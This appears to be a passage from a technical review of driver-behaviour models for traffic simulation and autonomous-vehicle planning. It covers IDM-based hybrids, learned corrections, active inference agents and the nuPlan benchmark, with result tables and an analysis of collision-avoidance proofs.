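For the main test, the team randomly drew 15 scenarios of 20 vehicles each from each dataset. Each model then controlled the 20 vehicles for five seconds. The comparison included the IDM with its default parameters, the IDM with parameters fitted offline by least squares, a GAIL network from the team's earlier work, and two trivial models, one that keeps every car at its starting speed and one that accelerates every car at 1 m/s².

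| Model | Position RMSE, NGSIM (m) | Position RMSE, highD (m) | Collisions, NGSIM | Collisions, highD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 5.90 | 8.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Default IDM | 27.78 | 18.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Least-squares IDM | 7.34 | 35.13 | 0 | 0 |
| GAIL | 10.42 | 13.63 | 53 | 15 |
| Constant speed | 6.24 | 2.42 | 113 | 0 |
| Constant acceleration | 12.64 | 11.01 | 119 | 27 |

The hybrid did not collide, and it was closer to the real drivers than GAIL was on both motorways. This shows that a model with more parameters does not necessarily fit people better. The hybrid had two parameters chosen for each driver, while the GAIL network had far more but used the same ones for everyone.

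The least-squares row shows how an offline average can go wrong. Its desired speed of 17.8 m/s (64 km/h) suits congested traffic, but at 28 m/s, about the average speed in highD, a car with these parameters brakes at nearly 4 m/s² even on an empty road.

However, the hybrid's lead over constant speed on NGSIM is only 0.34 m, and results varied by about 2 m between scenarios, so the lead may be due to chance. The clear difference between the two models is in collisions, but those counts are best read as a ranking. The paper gives them with a margin, such as 113 ± 18, which suggests an average per scenario. Twenty cars can hardly have 113 separate crashes in five seconds, so the paper probably counts the same overlap again at each time step.

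The paper also does not state whether the filter had already processed the same five seconds that the hybrid had to reproduce. If it had, the 5.90 m figure measures how well the hybrid fits known driving rather than how well it predicts. The constant-speed model used no driving data beyond the starting speed.

### Why constant speed won on highD

Most highD traffic flows freely and its drivers hardly accelerate, so a model that simply holds each car's speed is hard to beat over five seconds. The hybrid's position error at the end of that time is about 8 m, the same as a constant acceleration error of 0.64 m/s² would produce.

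Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect the two parameters that they left at their defaults, the time gap and the minimum gap. A calculation supports them. Take a driver who is content to follow at 28 m/s with a gap of 25 m, behind a leader at the same speed. With the default values, the desired gap is 30 m, and the gap term alone comes to (30/25)² = 1.44. Even with an infinite desired speed, the IDM's output is

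3 × (1 − 1.44) ≈ −1.3 m/s²

The real driver carries on, but the simulated one brakes whatever the value of v₀. Such drivers are common in highD. Jiang and colleagues estimated the time gap and the minimum gap as well as the desired speed when they fitted the IDM to that dataset, but they did so offline.

With a longer gap, the filter can find a desired speed that gives zero acceleration, but this speed depends on the gap. For a driver holding 28 m/s, it is 34.4 m/s at a gap of 40 m and 30.1 m/s at 60 m. The fitted "desired speed" therefore partly compensates for a time gap that does not suit the driver.

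Zhang and Sun had a related problem. Their recordings contained no free-flowing traffic, so they had little evidence of how fast anyone wanted to drive. They estimated one car driver's desired speed as 15.6 m/s when they fitted that driver alone and 29.6 m/s with the hierarchical version of the same model. A parameter with a physical meaning can therefore have a fitted value that doesn't reliably measure anything, which weakens the case for calling the fitted model interpretable.

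### Merging

The plain IDM reacts only to the car ahead in its own lane, so it takes no account of a car about to join from a slip road. The cooperative IDM adds a parameter c between 0 and 1. A driver on the main road compares two times: how long the merging car needs to reach the merge point, and how long their own car needs. As Kruse and colleagues state the rule, the driver yields if

merging car's time < c × own time

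To yield, the driver applies the IDM as if the merging car were already in the lane ahead. Otherwise the driver ignores it. If the merging car is 4 seconds from the merge point and the driver's own car is 5 seconds away, a driver with c = 0.9 yields and one with c = 0.7 does not. (The 2021 paper by Bhattacharyya and colleagues prints the two times the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

That paper runs the filter with eight parameters instead of two. After processing each driver, the program pools the particles from all the drivers and starts the next round from that pool. The simulated drivers then draw their parameters from the resulting distribution. The merging model therefore describes a varied population more than it describes each individual driver, which is what a traffic simulator needs.

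The team used 15 merging scenarios from the INTERACTION dataset, which averaged 50 seconds and contained 87 vehicles in all. The paper calls its collision measure a "collision fraction", although one value is well above 1, so the figures are probably percentages:

| Model | Collision measure | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IDM | 7.66 | Ignores merging cars |
| IDM fitted by least squares | 1.28 | Speeds closer to the real ones |
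| Cooperative IDM with c = 1 | 0 | Speeds fall towards zero |
| Hybrid | 0 | Positions and speeds closest to the real ones |

The most cautious rule avoided collisions by nearly stopping, so it would have scored as well as the hybrid on collisions alone. The hybrid's safety advantage over least squares is small, since 1.28% of 87 vehicles is about one car. Its closer match to real positions and speeds is the stronger result.

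The team also showed ten videos to 21 people, who had to say whether each showed real traffic or the model's. The printed results list 119 correct judgements (60 of real videos and 59 of synthetic ones) and 94 wrong ones (49 synthetic videos taken for real and 45 real ones taken for synthetic). That makes 213 judgements, although 21 people judging ten videos make only 210. The discrepancy hardly matters, since the printed counts give an accuracy of 55.87% and the stated accuracy is 55.71%, or 117 correct out of 210. Guessing would give about 50%, and with so few judgements 56% is not clearly better, so the viewers could not reliably tell the difference. However, ten videos are a small sample of the model's driving, and a passable video is little evidence of how the model behaves in rare situations.

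Readable parameters also let a person create traffic by hand. In the same paper, the team set up two scenes of 16 cars, one congested and one free-flowing, mainly by choosing different desired speeds and gaps. In the free-flowing scene, the average time gap was 5 seconds. Followers that started closer than this immediately braked sharply, which the team concede is not very realistic. But both the cause and the remedy were easy to find. The cars can start further apart, or the scene can be given time to settle first.

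### Using the estimate in a planner

Kruse and colleagues used the filter in a planner for merging in front of another car. The filter estimates the other car's c from its movements, and the planner uses that estimate to choose the merging car's acceleration. They ran 500 simulated trials for each strategy, half with a fully cooperative driver and half with one who ignored the merging car. They recorded "hard braking" whenever the two cars came within 15 m of each other.

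| Planner's assumption about the other driver | Hard braking, cooperative driver | Hard braking, uncooperative driver |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates c with the filter | 0% | 0% |
| Always uncooperative | 0% | 0% |
| Always cooperative | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| Stochastic IDM, no model of cooperation | 4.0% | 100% |

Trusting other drivers too much was clearly dangerous. But the planner that always expected the worst did as well as the one that estimated c, and it merged sooner with cooperative drivers because it accelerated into the gap. The test therefore does not show a benefit from estimating c. The test was also easy for the filter, because the simulated driver followed exactly the rule that the filter assumed.

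### Zero collisions is an observation

The 2020 paper's abstract claims "collision free trajectories", and both papers attribute the absence of collisions to the IDM's form. Learning the desired speed v₀ does not undermine this, because the IDM's collision proof holds for any positive v₀. This is an attractive feature of the hybrid, since the model can be fitted to a driver without changing the part of the formula that prevents collisions.

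The random term, however, can cause a collision, because a normal distribution has no upper limit and a simulator applies each draw for a whole time step. The probability that a single draw carries the follower into the leader is never zero, though it may be negligible. At equal speeds and a gap of 1 m, for example, a collision within a 0.1-second step would take an acceleration of 200 m/s². A run of moderately bad draws is more likely to cause a collision, but the model does not rule out either.

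Limiting the noise could repair the proof. The proof uses a constant B, the leader's lowest acceleration minus the follower's highest, which is normally negative. If no noise draw could add more than N to the follower's acceleration, the same inequality would hold with the more negative constant B − N. The guaranteed minimum distance would shrink but remain above zero, and the proof would still depend on its other assumptions.

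The test covered only 50 minutes of driving in total, with 300 vehicles driving for five seconds on each motorway, and included no staged emergencies. A model that crashes far more often than human drivers could still have no collisions in that time.

The noise also changes a car's speed less than real human variation does. The stochastic IDM draws new noise at every step, and these draws largely cancel out, as in the mixture models. Zhang and Sun found that real deviations from the IDM stay strongly correlated over about 1.5 seconds and fade out only after about five. With σ = 0.2 m/s², typical of their estimates, and no correction by the IDM, independent draws five times a second change a car's speed by about 0.2 m/s after five seconds, while persistent deviations of the same size change it by about 0.75 m/s.

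When Zhang and Sun added this persistence to their model, the typical error in the gap fell from 0.35 to 0.22 m in three-second simulations of one car driver. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023) also argues that independent errors are often unrealistic. A more realistic hybrid would thus have larger and longer lapses, and it would need testing again to see whether it still avoids collisions.

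### Drivers who change

The 2020 and 2021 papers and the merge planner all assume that a driver's style stays fixed during the observation. This may be reasonable over five seconds, and the noise added to the particles lets the estimate drift a little. But a driver who looks relaxed for several seconds can suddenly become impatient, and by then the filter will have discarded most of the particles that describe an impatient driver.

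*Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* (Zhang, Wu and Sun, 2025) lets the driver switch between several sets of IDM parameters, such as one for closing a gap aggressively and one for following cautiously. A second hidden variable tracks the surrounding traffic. Zhang, Wu and Sun fitted the model to 100 pairs of cars in highD and argue that a single set of parameters averages over distinct kinds of behaviour. The fitting is done offline, takes 8,000 rounds of sampling and uses the whole recording, including what the driver did later. A car on the road does not have that later data, but they say the method could be adapted to use only past observations.

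*Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) uses a simpler method, adding two parameters to the IDM+, one of the variants that Punzo and colleagues tested. These make the driver's response change when the motion of the vehicle ahead changes sharply. On the Interstate 80 recordings, the extended model had lower errors than the IDM+, and the original parameters kept plausible values.

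The 2020 filter was also too slow to run in real time in dense traffic, although it is online in the sense that it goes through the data once. On an eight-core desktop processor, it took 30 seconds to process five seconds of traffic with 20 vehicles, which is six times too slow. If the time grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, that computer could keep up with about three.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a particle filter to follow changes in a driver within seconds as a partly automated car hands back control. The filter tracks four quantities: two describe how inaccurately the driver judges distances, one how strongly they react to an approaching obstacle, and one their reaction delay. The particles drift at random between observations so that the estimates can change with the driver.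 In a driving simulator with 41 participants, the adaptive model detected more hazardous takeovers than versions with fixed parameters, and warned of them earlier. The estimates also correlated with measurements of the drivers' eyes.

However, the driver model in that study is a neural network rather than the IDM. It was trained by reinforcement learning and takes the four quantities as inputs. A person can read the estimated delay or caution from it, but its response to a closing gap is learned, so the IDM's collision proof does not apply to it.

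## Learned models with driving structure built in

The takeover model of Sun and colleagues is one of several that build driving knowledge into a neural network, and what these models gain depends on where they build it in. If the network only sets the parameters of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the IDM's proof of collision avoidance can still apply. The proof generally does not apply if the network corrects the IDM's output or only learns from the IDM during training, even if the network is easy to interpret.

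### A network that fills in the IDM

Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases*, put the IDM formula at the end of a neural network. The network describes a driver through the five IDM parameters, and the formula works out what that driver would do. The setting is a merge, where drivers on the main road may yield to a car on the slip road or ignore it. One prediction takes five steps:

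1. A network with memory reads the last three seconds of traffic.
2. From this history, the model calculates a probability distribution over six hidden numbers and draws a sample. Different samples stand for different drivers who could have produced the same history.
3. A decoder turns the sample into the five IDM parameters.
4. The IDM calculates two accelerations, one for following the car ahead and one for following the merging car as if it were already in the lane.
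5. The network divides the driver's attention between the two cars, using weights that add up to 1. The weighted average of the two accelerations is the action.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat every tenth of a second. The attention can change each time, but the five parameters stay fixed for the whole prediction.

In step 3, each parameter has to lie between the values for the most timid and the most aggressive driver:

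parameter = timid value + (aggressive value − timid value) × fraction

A logistic function maps the decoder's raw output to a fraction between 0 and 1. As this fraction increases, the desired speed rises from 15 to 25 m/s, the time gap falls from 2 to 0.5 s, the minimum gap falls from 5 to 1 m, and the acceleration and braking parameters rise from 2 to 4 m/s².

Suppose the fraction is 0.8 for all five parameters. The driver wants to travel at 23 m/s with a time gap of 0.8 s and a minimum gap of 1.8 m, and has acceleration and braking parameters of 3.6 m/s². The driver is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a car at the same speed, while a car on the slip road is 20 m ahead and travelling at 17 m/s. Following the car ahead requires +0.8 m/s², and following the merging car requires −4.6 m/s². The model outputs +0.3 m/s² if the merging car gets 10% of the driver's attention, and −4.1 m/s² if it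 gets 90%. A person can therefore tell whether a predicted failure to brake comes from an aggressive driver or an inattentive one.

Arbabi and colleagues trained and tested the model in a simulator whose drivers followed the IDM, MOBIL and the cooperative yielding rule. The training data covered 1,500 drivers and about three hours of driving. For the test, they ran each model ten times through 210 recorded trajectories:

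| Model | Training method | Collisions in 2,100 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural IDM | Whole drives | 19 | 0.9% |
| Similar network without the IDM layer | Whole drives | 50 | 2.4% |
| Plain network | Single steps | 132 | 6.3% |
| Network with memory | Single steps | 193 | 9.1% |
| Network with a hidden driving style | Single steps | 220 | 10.5% |

The neural IDM and the similar network without the IDM layer also had the lowest errors in speed and position, with little difference between them. The second row is the fairest comparison, and it suggests that the IDM layer cut collisions by about 60% without reducing accuracy. The difference between the top two rows and the rest is larger. The top two models drove for five seconds at a time during training, so they had to deal with their own errors, which probably matters at least as much as the IDM formula.

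The test also favours the neural IDM, because the simulated drivers used the same formula that the network contains. Arbabi and colleagues do not establish how far the gains extend to real drivers.

### How much of the proof survives

The IDM's collision proof needs the follower's braking to grow without limit as the gap closes. Parameters that vary within fixed ranges do not disturb this. With the ranges above, the acceleration parameter never exceeds 4 m/s² and never falls below 2 m/s², and the minimum gap is at least 1 m. While the car follows its leader, the gap g therefore satisfies

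g″ ≥ B + 2/g²

where B is the leader's lowest acceleration minus 4. This is the inequality that Albeaik and colleagues used, with the worst permitted values filled in. It holds whatever the network outputs, even if the parameters change at every step, so a badly trained network could produce a strange driver but not a rear-end collision.

The published model also weakens this result because Arbabi and colleagues limit the IDM's braking to 6 m/s² to keep training stable. (The paper prints this limit as a minimum but must mean a maximum, since a minimum would make every car brake at 6 m/s² or harder.) The limit is realistic, but a car closing on its leader at 15 m/s now needs almost 19 m to avoid a collision, so the proof no longer holds.

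The attention weights can reduce the braking further. If the model computes the full −6 m/s² for the car ahead and +1 m/s² for the merging car, and weights them equally, the driver brakes at only 2.5 m/s². Without the braking limit, the proof could still hold if the car ahead always kept some fixed minimum of attention, because a fixed share of unlimited braking is still unlimited, but the model sets no such minimum. The braking limit and the attention weights may explain some of the model's 19 collisions, though the paper does not trace the causes.

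The network also estimates some of the readable parameters less accurately than others. In one example scene, it recovered the driver's desired speed, time gap and braking parameter well, but was further off on the minimum gap and maximum acceleration. Arbabi and colleagues explain that the minimum gap hardly affects the IDM's output outside a traffic jam, so training barely penalises a wrong value. Yet the collision proof depends on the minimum gap, which stays above zero because of its fixed range rather than because of the data.

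### Learning a distribution over the parameters

*A Gray Box Model for Characterizing Driver Behavior* (Jung, Senanayake and Kochenderfer, 2022) extends the Stanford work on particle filters to lane changes, without using a neural network. A "gray box" combines a readable white box with a black box. The method learns a probability distribution over four parameters for each driver: the desired speed, the randomness of the acceleration, MOBIL's politeness factor, and λ, which sets how firmly the driver follows MOBIL's incentive test. The other parameters keep the values of Kesting and colleagues' "normal" driver or similar defaults.

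Instead of a yes-or-no decision, the incentive test now gives a probability of changing lane:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−λC))

Here C is the weighted gain in acceleration minus the threshold. The safety test still sets the probability to zero if the new follower would have to brake too hard. A person can interpret each parameter, but λ takes some care because the model applies the probability at every time step. For an unattractive lane change with C = −1, the probability per step is 27% with λ = 1 and under 1% with λ = 5. If the model makes ten independent draws per second, a driver with λ = 1 has a 96% chance of starting that lane change within a second.

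Jung and colleagues fitted the parameters by expectation maximisation and compared the result with a particle filter and with the default rules, using motorway recordings from the INTERACTION dataset:

| Model | Average position error over 5 s (m) | Same, with 50 data points per vehicle (m) | Collision frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default IDM and MOBIL | 4.22 | | 0 |
| Particle filter | 1.53 | 3.38 | 0.0059 |
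| Expectation maximisation | 1.62 | 2.71 | 0.0032 |

Fitting four parameters cut the position error by more than half, but both fitted models had collisions and the default rules did not. Jung and colleagues attribute the collisions to randomness, which also removes the stochastic IDM's guarantee.

The collision counts may also be too low. The paper counts a collision during a lane change only if two vehicles come within 0.5 metres of each other. If it measures that distance between the vehicles' centres, as its car-following rule suggests, it will miss most sideswipes.

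### Adding a correction to the formula

Another approach is to let a formula do most of the work and learn what it leaves over:

acceleration = formula's output + learned correction

The proof that the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) avoids collisions no longer holds if the learned correction to its acceleration can take any value. For example, if the IDM outputs −8 m/s² and the correction adds 8 m/s², the car keeps its speed and drives into the vehicle ahead. The proof still holds if the correction has a fixed limit, just as it does for bounded noise.

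Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Koopman Learning for Data-Efficient System Identification of Automated Vehicle Dynamics*, use such a correction to learn how an unfamiliar car with adaptive cruise control responds to traffic. The method has only 5 to 11 seconds of observation to work with. It first fits either the IDM or a simpler constant-headway law:

acceleration = k₁ × (s − s₀ − Tv) − k₂Δv

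where k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to errors in the gap and to the closing speed. It then holds these parameters fixed and learns a correction from nine or ten simple terms, such as the gap, the speed, and the product of the two. To avoid calculating accelerations from noisy speed measurements, it fits changes in speed over short intervals.

The team tested the method on 236 episodes from OpenACC, which contains recordings of production cars, and on a smaller dataset of their own. The constant-headway version is a formula with a few learned coefficients, far less flexible than a neural network. With little data per vehicle, its speed errors, averaged over the observation times, were 16.0% and 15.4% lower than those of the best neural networks. However, the forecasts used the lead vehicle's actual future speed, which would not be available on the road.

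The constant-headway law does not itself guarantee collision avoidance, because its braking stays finite even at contact. With k₁ = 0.2, k₂ = 0.5, s₀ = 3 m and T = 1.5 s, a car travelling at 20 m/s and closing at 15 m/s brakes at about 14 m/s² at the moment of contact, which is high but finite. The IDM version does better. Its correction also stays finite as the gap closes, so the IDM's gap term eventually outweighs it as long as speeds remain bounded. But the learned coefficients have no preset limit, so nobody can state a minimum distance in advance.

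The correction also makes the formula's parameters less informative, because they no longer determine the following distance on their own. With the values above, the steady gap at 20 m/s is 33 m. A constant correction of +0.4 m/s² shortens it to 31 m, although the fitted time gap is still 1.5 s.

Li and colleagues used the error left after model fitting to distinguish human drivers from cruise control. The variance of this error was about eleven times larger for human drivers, and a single threshold separated the two with 85.4% balanced accuracy. However, the study included only two human drivers.

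### Penalising departures during training

In physics-informed learning, the formula influences the network only during training. Mo, Shi and Di (2020), in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models*, train a network on two errors at once:

loss = w × (error against recorded drivers) + (1 − w) × (error against the formula)

The researchers measure the second error at "collocation states", which are combinations of gap, speed and closing speed that they choose themselves. The formula supplies the answer at these states without recorded driving data, so the researchers can include states that are under-represented in the recordings.

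On recordings from US 101, networks trained with the IDM predicted acceleration better than either the IDM alone or the same networks trained without it. The advantage was largest with little data. This is to be expected, because the networks had roughly 330,000 parameters and were trained on only 5 to 100 recorded moments, plus 50 collocation states. The 50 stretches of driving used were also chosen for their similarity, so the test gives little evidence about varied drivers.

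After training, only the network drives. The loss only rewards agreement with the classical formulas, on average, at the chosen states, although Rahmani and colleagues describe such networks as "constrained" to agree with them. Even if the network matched the formulas exactly at all 50 states, the proof would not apply to it. The proof requires unbounded braking, but Mo and colleagues' network uses units whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, which limits its braking however small the gap becomes.

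In one version, Mo and colleagues estimate the IDM's parameters and train the network together. A person can read the resulting values, such as a time gap of 0.5 s, but they describe the formula that guided the training, and the network may drive differently. In a simulated test that used the optimal velocity model instead, the most accurate value of w rose with the amount of data until it reached 1, at which point the formula no longer influenced the training.

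Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, replace the formula with a large language model. They ask it for suitable accelerations across a wide range of situations, train a small network on the answers, and add conditions for stable traffic to the loss. One of these, string stability, means that a small disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car. For the constant-headway law, their condition reduces to

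k₁T² + 2k₂T > 2

With k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.5, a time gap of 1.5 s gives 1.95 and just fails, while 1.6 s gives 2.11 and passes. A developer can check the same condition on a trained network by calculating its derivatives, which is an advantage of a small model. But the condition concerns small disturbances around steady driving, so a network that satisfies it can still hit a stationary car.

### Beliefs that a person can inspect

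The Active Inference Driving Agent builds in a theory of how people think. According to active inference, a theory from neuroscience, people carry a model of the world in their heads and choose actions that bring about the states they prefer and reduce their uncertainty. Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, turn this into a driver with 20 possible "states of the road". At each step, the agent updates its belief about which state it is in:

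new belief in a state ∝ probability of the observation in that state × predicted probability of the state

Suppose an agent with only two states, "closing on the car ahead" and "not closing", gives the first a 10% probability. It then observes the image of that car growing at a rate eight times as likely when closing as when not, which raises the probability of "closing" to 47%. The agent compares actions by how far their expected results are from its preferred states and how much uncertainty they would leave.

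Training sets nearly everything in this scheme, 7,670 parameters in all. These determine what each state looks like, how states follow one another, which states the driver prefers and how far ahead the driver plans. A person can plot these parts and follow the agent's beliefs over time. The learned preference, for example, peaks at a distance of 18 m with no difference in speed. Interpreting these parts also requires some caution, because a driver who likes short gaps and one who expects the gap to grow would behave alike. Wei and colleagues therefore add a training term that favours beliefs that predict the recorded traffic well.

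They trained the agent on data from a motorway in China and compared it with the IDM and two cloned networks. In the lanes used for training, the agent predicted unseen drivers' accelerations best. In closed loop, it stayed closer to the real drivers than the IDM did, though a plain cloned network came even closer. The IDM never collided, while the agent's collision rate in those lanes ranged from 1% or less to considerably more across 15 training runs that differed only in their random starting points.

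Wei and colleagues then examined one crash. The agent began to brake correctly, but its belief stopped changing as the danger grew, because it had learned no state for a near-crash from its crash-free training data. Its beliefs always add up to 1, like the weights of a Gaussian mixture, so it settled on the closest state it had.

To correct this, the team replaced the learned model of how traffic moves with simple physics, which assumes that the leader keeps its speed. The repaired agent had no crashes in the test, but more of its simulated drives strayed far from the human ones. The repair also changed how the agent chooses actions, so the physics may not account for all of the improvement. Inspection helped the team find the fault and suggest a remedy, but it did not prevent the fault. There is still no proof that the repaired agent is safe beyond the scenes tested.

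*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) presents a model meant to reproduce how people respond to a sudden hazard, including how likely they are to crash.

### A readable reward that leads to crashes

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested a model that is about as interpretable as a learned driver model can be. The modelled driver chooses the actions that earn the most reward, and the reward has four terms: keeping to a desired speed, staying near the centre of a lane, staying on the road, and avoiding other vehicles. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, finds the weight each driver seems to give each term.

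The team took 5,581 lane changes to the left from the highD dataset and tried to fit a separate driver model to each, succeeding for 3,279. They then simulated each model in the scene it had been fitted to and gave it the exact future movements of the surrounding vehicles. The human drivers had all changed lane without crashing.

| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% |
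| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Followed the car ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

Under these very favourable conditions, 41.7% crashed or left the road. Even the successful lane changes were riskier than the human ones, with an average time gap of 0.85 s at the moment of crossing, compared with 1.05 s for human drivers.

Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the reward term for avoiding other vehicles. This term is a bell-curve penalty around each vehicle, with a fixed standard deviation of 1.4 m across the road. With lanes 4 m wide, moving from the next lane to a position directly behind or in front of another vehicle makes the penalty about sixty times larger. Human drivers do this whenever they change into an occupied lane, and the fitting procedure can match their behaviour only by giving the term a low weight. The simulated driver has the same low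 weight but still avoids the lane change, because entering the bell curve always adds a penalty. It therefore stays in its lane and runs into the slower vehicle ahead. Learning the weights made a flawed reward worse than it might have been with weights chosen by hand.

The driver's short planning horizon probably contributed. It is only 0.2 seconds, or about 6 m of travel at the average speed in the data, which is far too short for planning an overtaking manoeuvre.

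The readable form did help the team diagnose the problem. In 97% of the failed fits, the procedure was pushed towards a positive weight on deviations from the desired speed, which would describe a driver who prefers not to drive at that speed. The team suggest that restricting the signs of the weights might prevent this. But the collision weights that caused the crashes could have had the right sign and been too small, so the team recommend changing the reward, for example by basing the collision term on the time left before impact instead of on distance.

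## A rule-based planner against learned planners on the nuPlan benchmark

The simulated drivers that Siebinga and colleagues tested chose their actions by a readable score, looked 0.2 seconds ahead and often crashed. PDM-Closed, a 2023 planner, also uses a readable score, but it looks 4 seconds ahead and takes its candidate paths from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). On the nuPlan benchmark, it drove better than every learned planner its developers compared it with, but predicted human driving worse than all of them. Later work suggests that the benchmark itself may explain part of that result.

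### The benchmark and its score

Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe nuPlan in *Towards learning-based planning* as 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Their software picks out 73 types of scenario, such as double-parked cars or crowded pick-up points. They left out night driving and heavy rain because these would have made the recorded positions less accurate.

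Each test begins at a recorded moment and lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the almost error-free positions of other road users, and it returns a path. nuPlan has three modes:

- **Open-loop.** The planner forecasts the human driver's next 8 seconds, and the benchmark measures the errors in position and heading.
- **Closed-loop with replayed traffic.** The planner drives, and everyone else repeats their recorded movements.
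- **Closed-loop with reactive traffic.** The planner drives, and the IDM moves the other vehicles along their lanes. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat the recording.

For each closed-loop test, the score is

score = (product of the multipliers) × (weighted average of the other measures)

The multipliers cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against the traffic and failing to make progress. Each is 1 if the planner avoids that failure and can drop to 0 if it doesn't. The average gives a weight of 5 to keeping a safe time to collision, 5 to progress along the route, 4 to the speed limit and 2 to comfort. A planner that covers 80% of the expected distance and brakes uncomfortably, but does everything else well, gets (5 + 4 + 4 + 0)/16, or 81 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. It would get 0 if it also drove into another car, as would a planner that never moves.

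### How PDM-Closed drives

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built PDM-Closed because a single IDM driver was either too aggressive or too slow, depending on the desired speed they gave it. Their planner tries several drivers and picks one:

1. A search through the map finds the lanes that lead to the destination and extracts their centre line.
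2. A forecast assumes that every other road user will keep their present speed and direction. It runs for 8 seconds.
3. The IDM produces 15 proposals, each 4 seconds long. They combine five desired speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centre line, 1 metre to its left and 1 metre to its right.
4. The planner simulates each proposal with the same controller and vehicle model that nuPlan uses.
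5. A written scoring function rates the results for collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort.
6. The best proposal wins. If the planner expects even this one to end in a collision within 2 seconds, it brakes instead.

The forecast lets PDM-Closed react to a vehicle before it enters the car's lane, which the plain IDM does not do. If a van coming out of a side street will reach the lane in two seconds, PDM-Closed can predict that its fast proposals would hit the van and choose a slow one. When Dauner and colleagues removed the forecast, the reactive score fell from 92 to 86.

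According to *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), the emergency brake works only below 5 m/s (18 km/h) and brakes at about 4 m/s², which nuPlan still counts as comfortable.

### Strong driving, poor prediction

Dauner and colleagues compared the planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 14 types that has since become the usual test. PlanCNN drove best among the existing learned planners.

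| Planner | Reactive traffic | Replayed traffic | Open-loop prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Replayed human driver | 80 | 94 | 100 |

Even the plain IDM, then 23 years old, drove better than the learned planners. The open-loop (prediction) score has little to do with driving. PDM-Open, a small network by the same team, predicts best although it receives only the centre line and the car's own recent movements, with no information about other road users. In closed loop, its errors build up until the car leaves the road. PDM-Closed scores much lower in prediction because it may take a different lane from the human driver, which hardly affects how well it drives. Cutting the IDM's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s² raised its prediction score from 38 to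 48, while its reactive driving score fell from 77 to 54.

PDM-Hybrid combines the two by using a trained network to correct PDM-Closed's path, but only beyond the first 2 seconds. nuPlan's controller uses only those first 2 seconds, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed. Letting the network correct the whole path raised the prediction score to 87 but lowered the reactive driving score to 58.

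An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams, with an average of 90 over the three modes. Based on its Val14 scores, PDM-Closed alone would have averaged about 76, well behind the runner-up's 87. The network therefore probably decided the contest, although it did not affect how the car drove. The name "Hybrid" is misleading if readers take it to mean that learning improved the driving.

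PDM-Closed also had advantages that would not exist on the road. Its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's, and it simulates its proposals with nuPlan's standard controller, which lets it account for that controller's errors in tracking paths. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) report in *RAD-LAD* that a better controller raised one learned planner's Val14 score by 4 points without any change to the planner. Some of the gap between rule-based and learned planners in 2023 may therefore have come from PDM-Closed's closer match to the simulator.

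### Rule-based traffic as a judge

The IDM generates PDM-Closed's proposals, and in reactive mode it also drives the surrounding cars. The table shows a problem with this: the replayed human driver scores 94 among replayed traffic but only 80 among IDM cars, although the driving is identical. The IDM cars depart from the recording, and the replayed driver cannot respond to them.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces IDM with a diffusion model, a network that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. The model controls the road users that interact most strongly with the test car, judged by distance, relative speed and direction, and updates them ten times a second. The other road users follow their recorded movements.

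In examples from Peng and colleagues, an IDM car at a junction follows its centre line straight into the test car's path because it doesn't react to cars approaching from the side. The learned cars adjust their turns or give way. IDM drivers can therefore be reckless at junctions, though the complaint that they are too accommodating is fair within a lane.

The table below gives scores on Test14-Hard, a set of 272 difficult scenarios. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner are networks that imitate human drivers. The last column comes from *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025).

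| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human driver | 68.80 | 85.85 | 85.96 |
| IDM | 62.26 | 57.49 | 56.15 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 | 67.33 | 65.08 |
| PlanTF | 60.34 | 73.41 | 69.70 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 | 75.99 |

With learned traffic, PDM-Closed loses 8 points and PlanTF gains 13, so the order reverses. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners benefit from the simplified behaviour of rule-based traffic. The human driver's rise of 17 points supports this conclusion. The human drive went well on a real street but scores only 69 with rule-based traffic, so simulation with such traffic is a poor way to evaluate planners, at least in hard scenarios.

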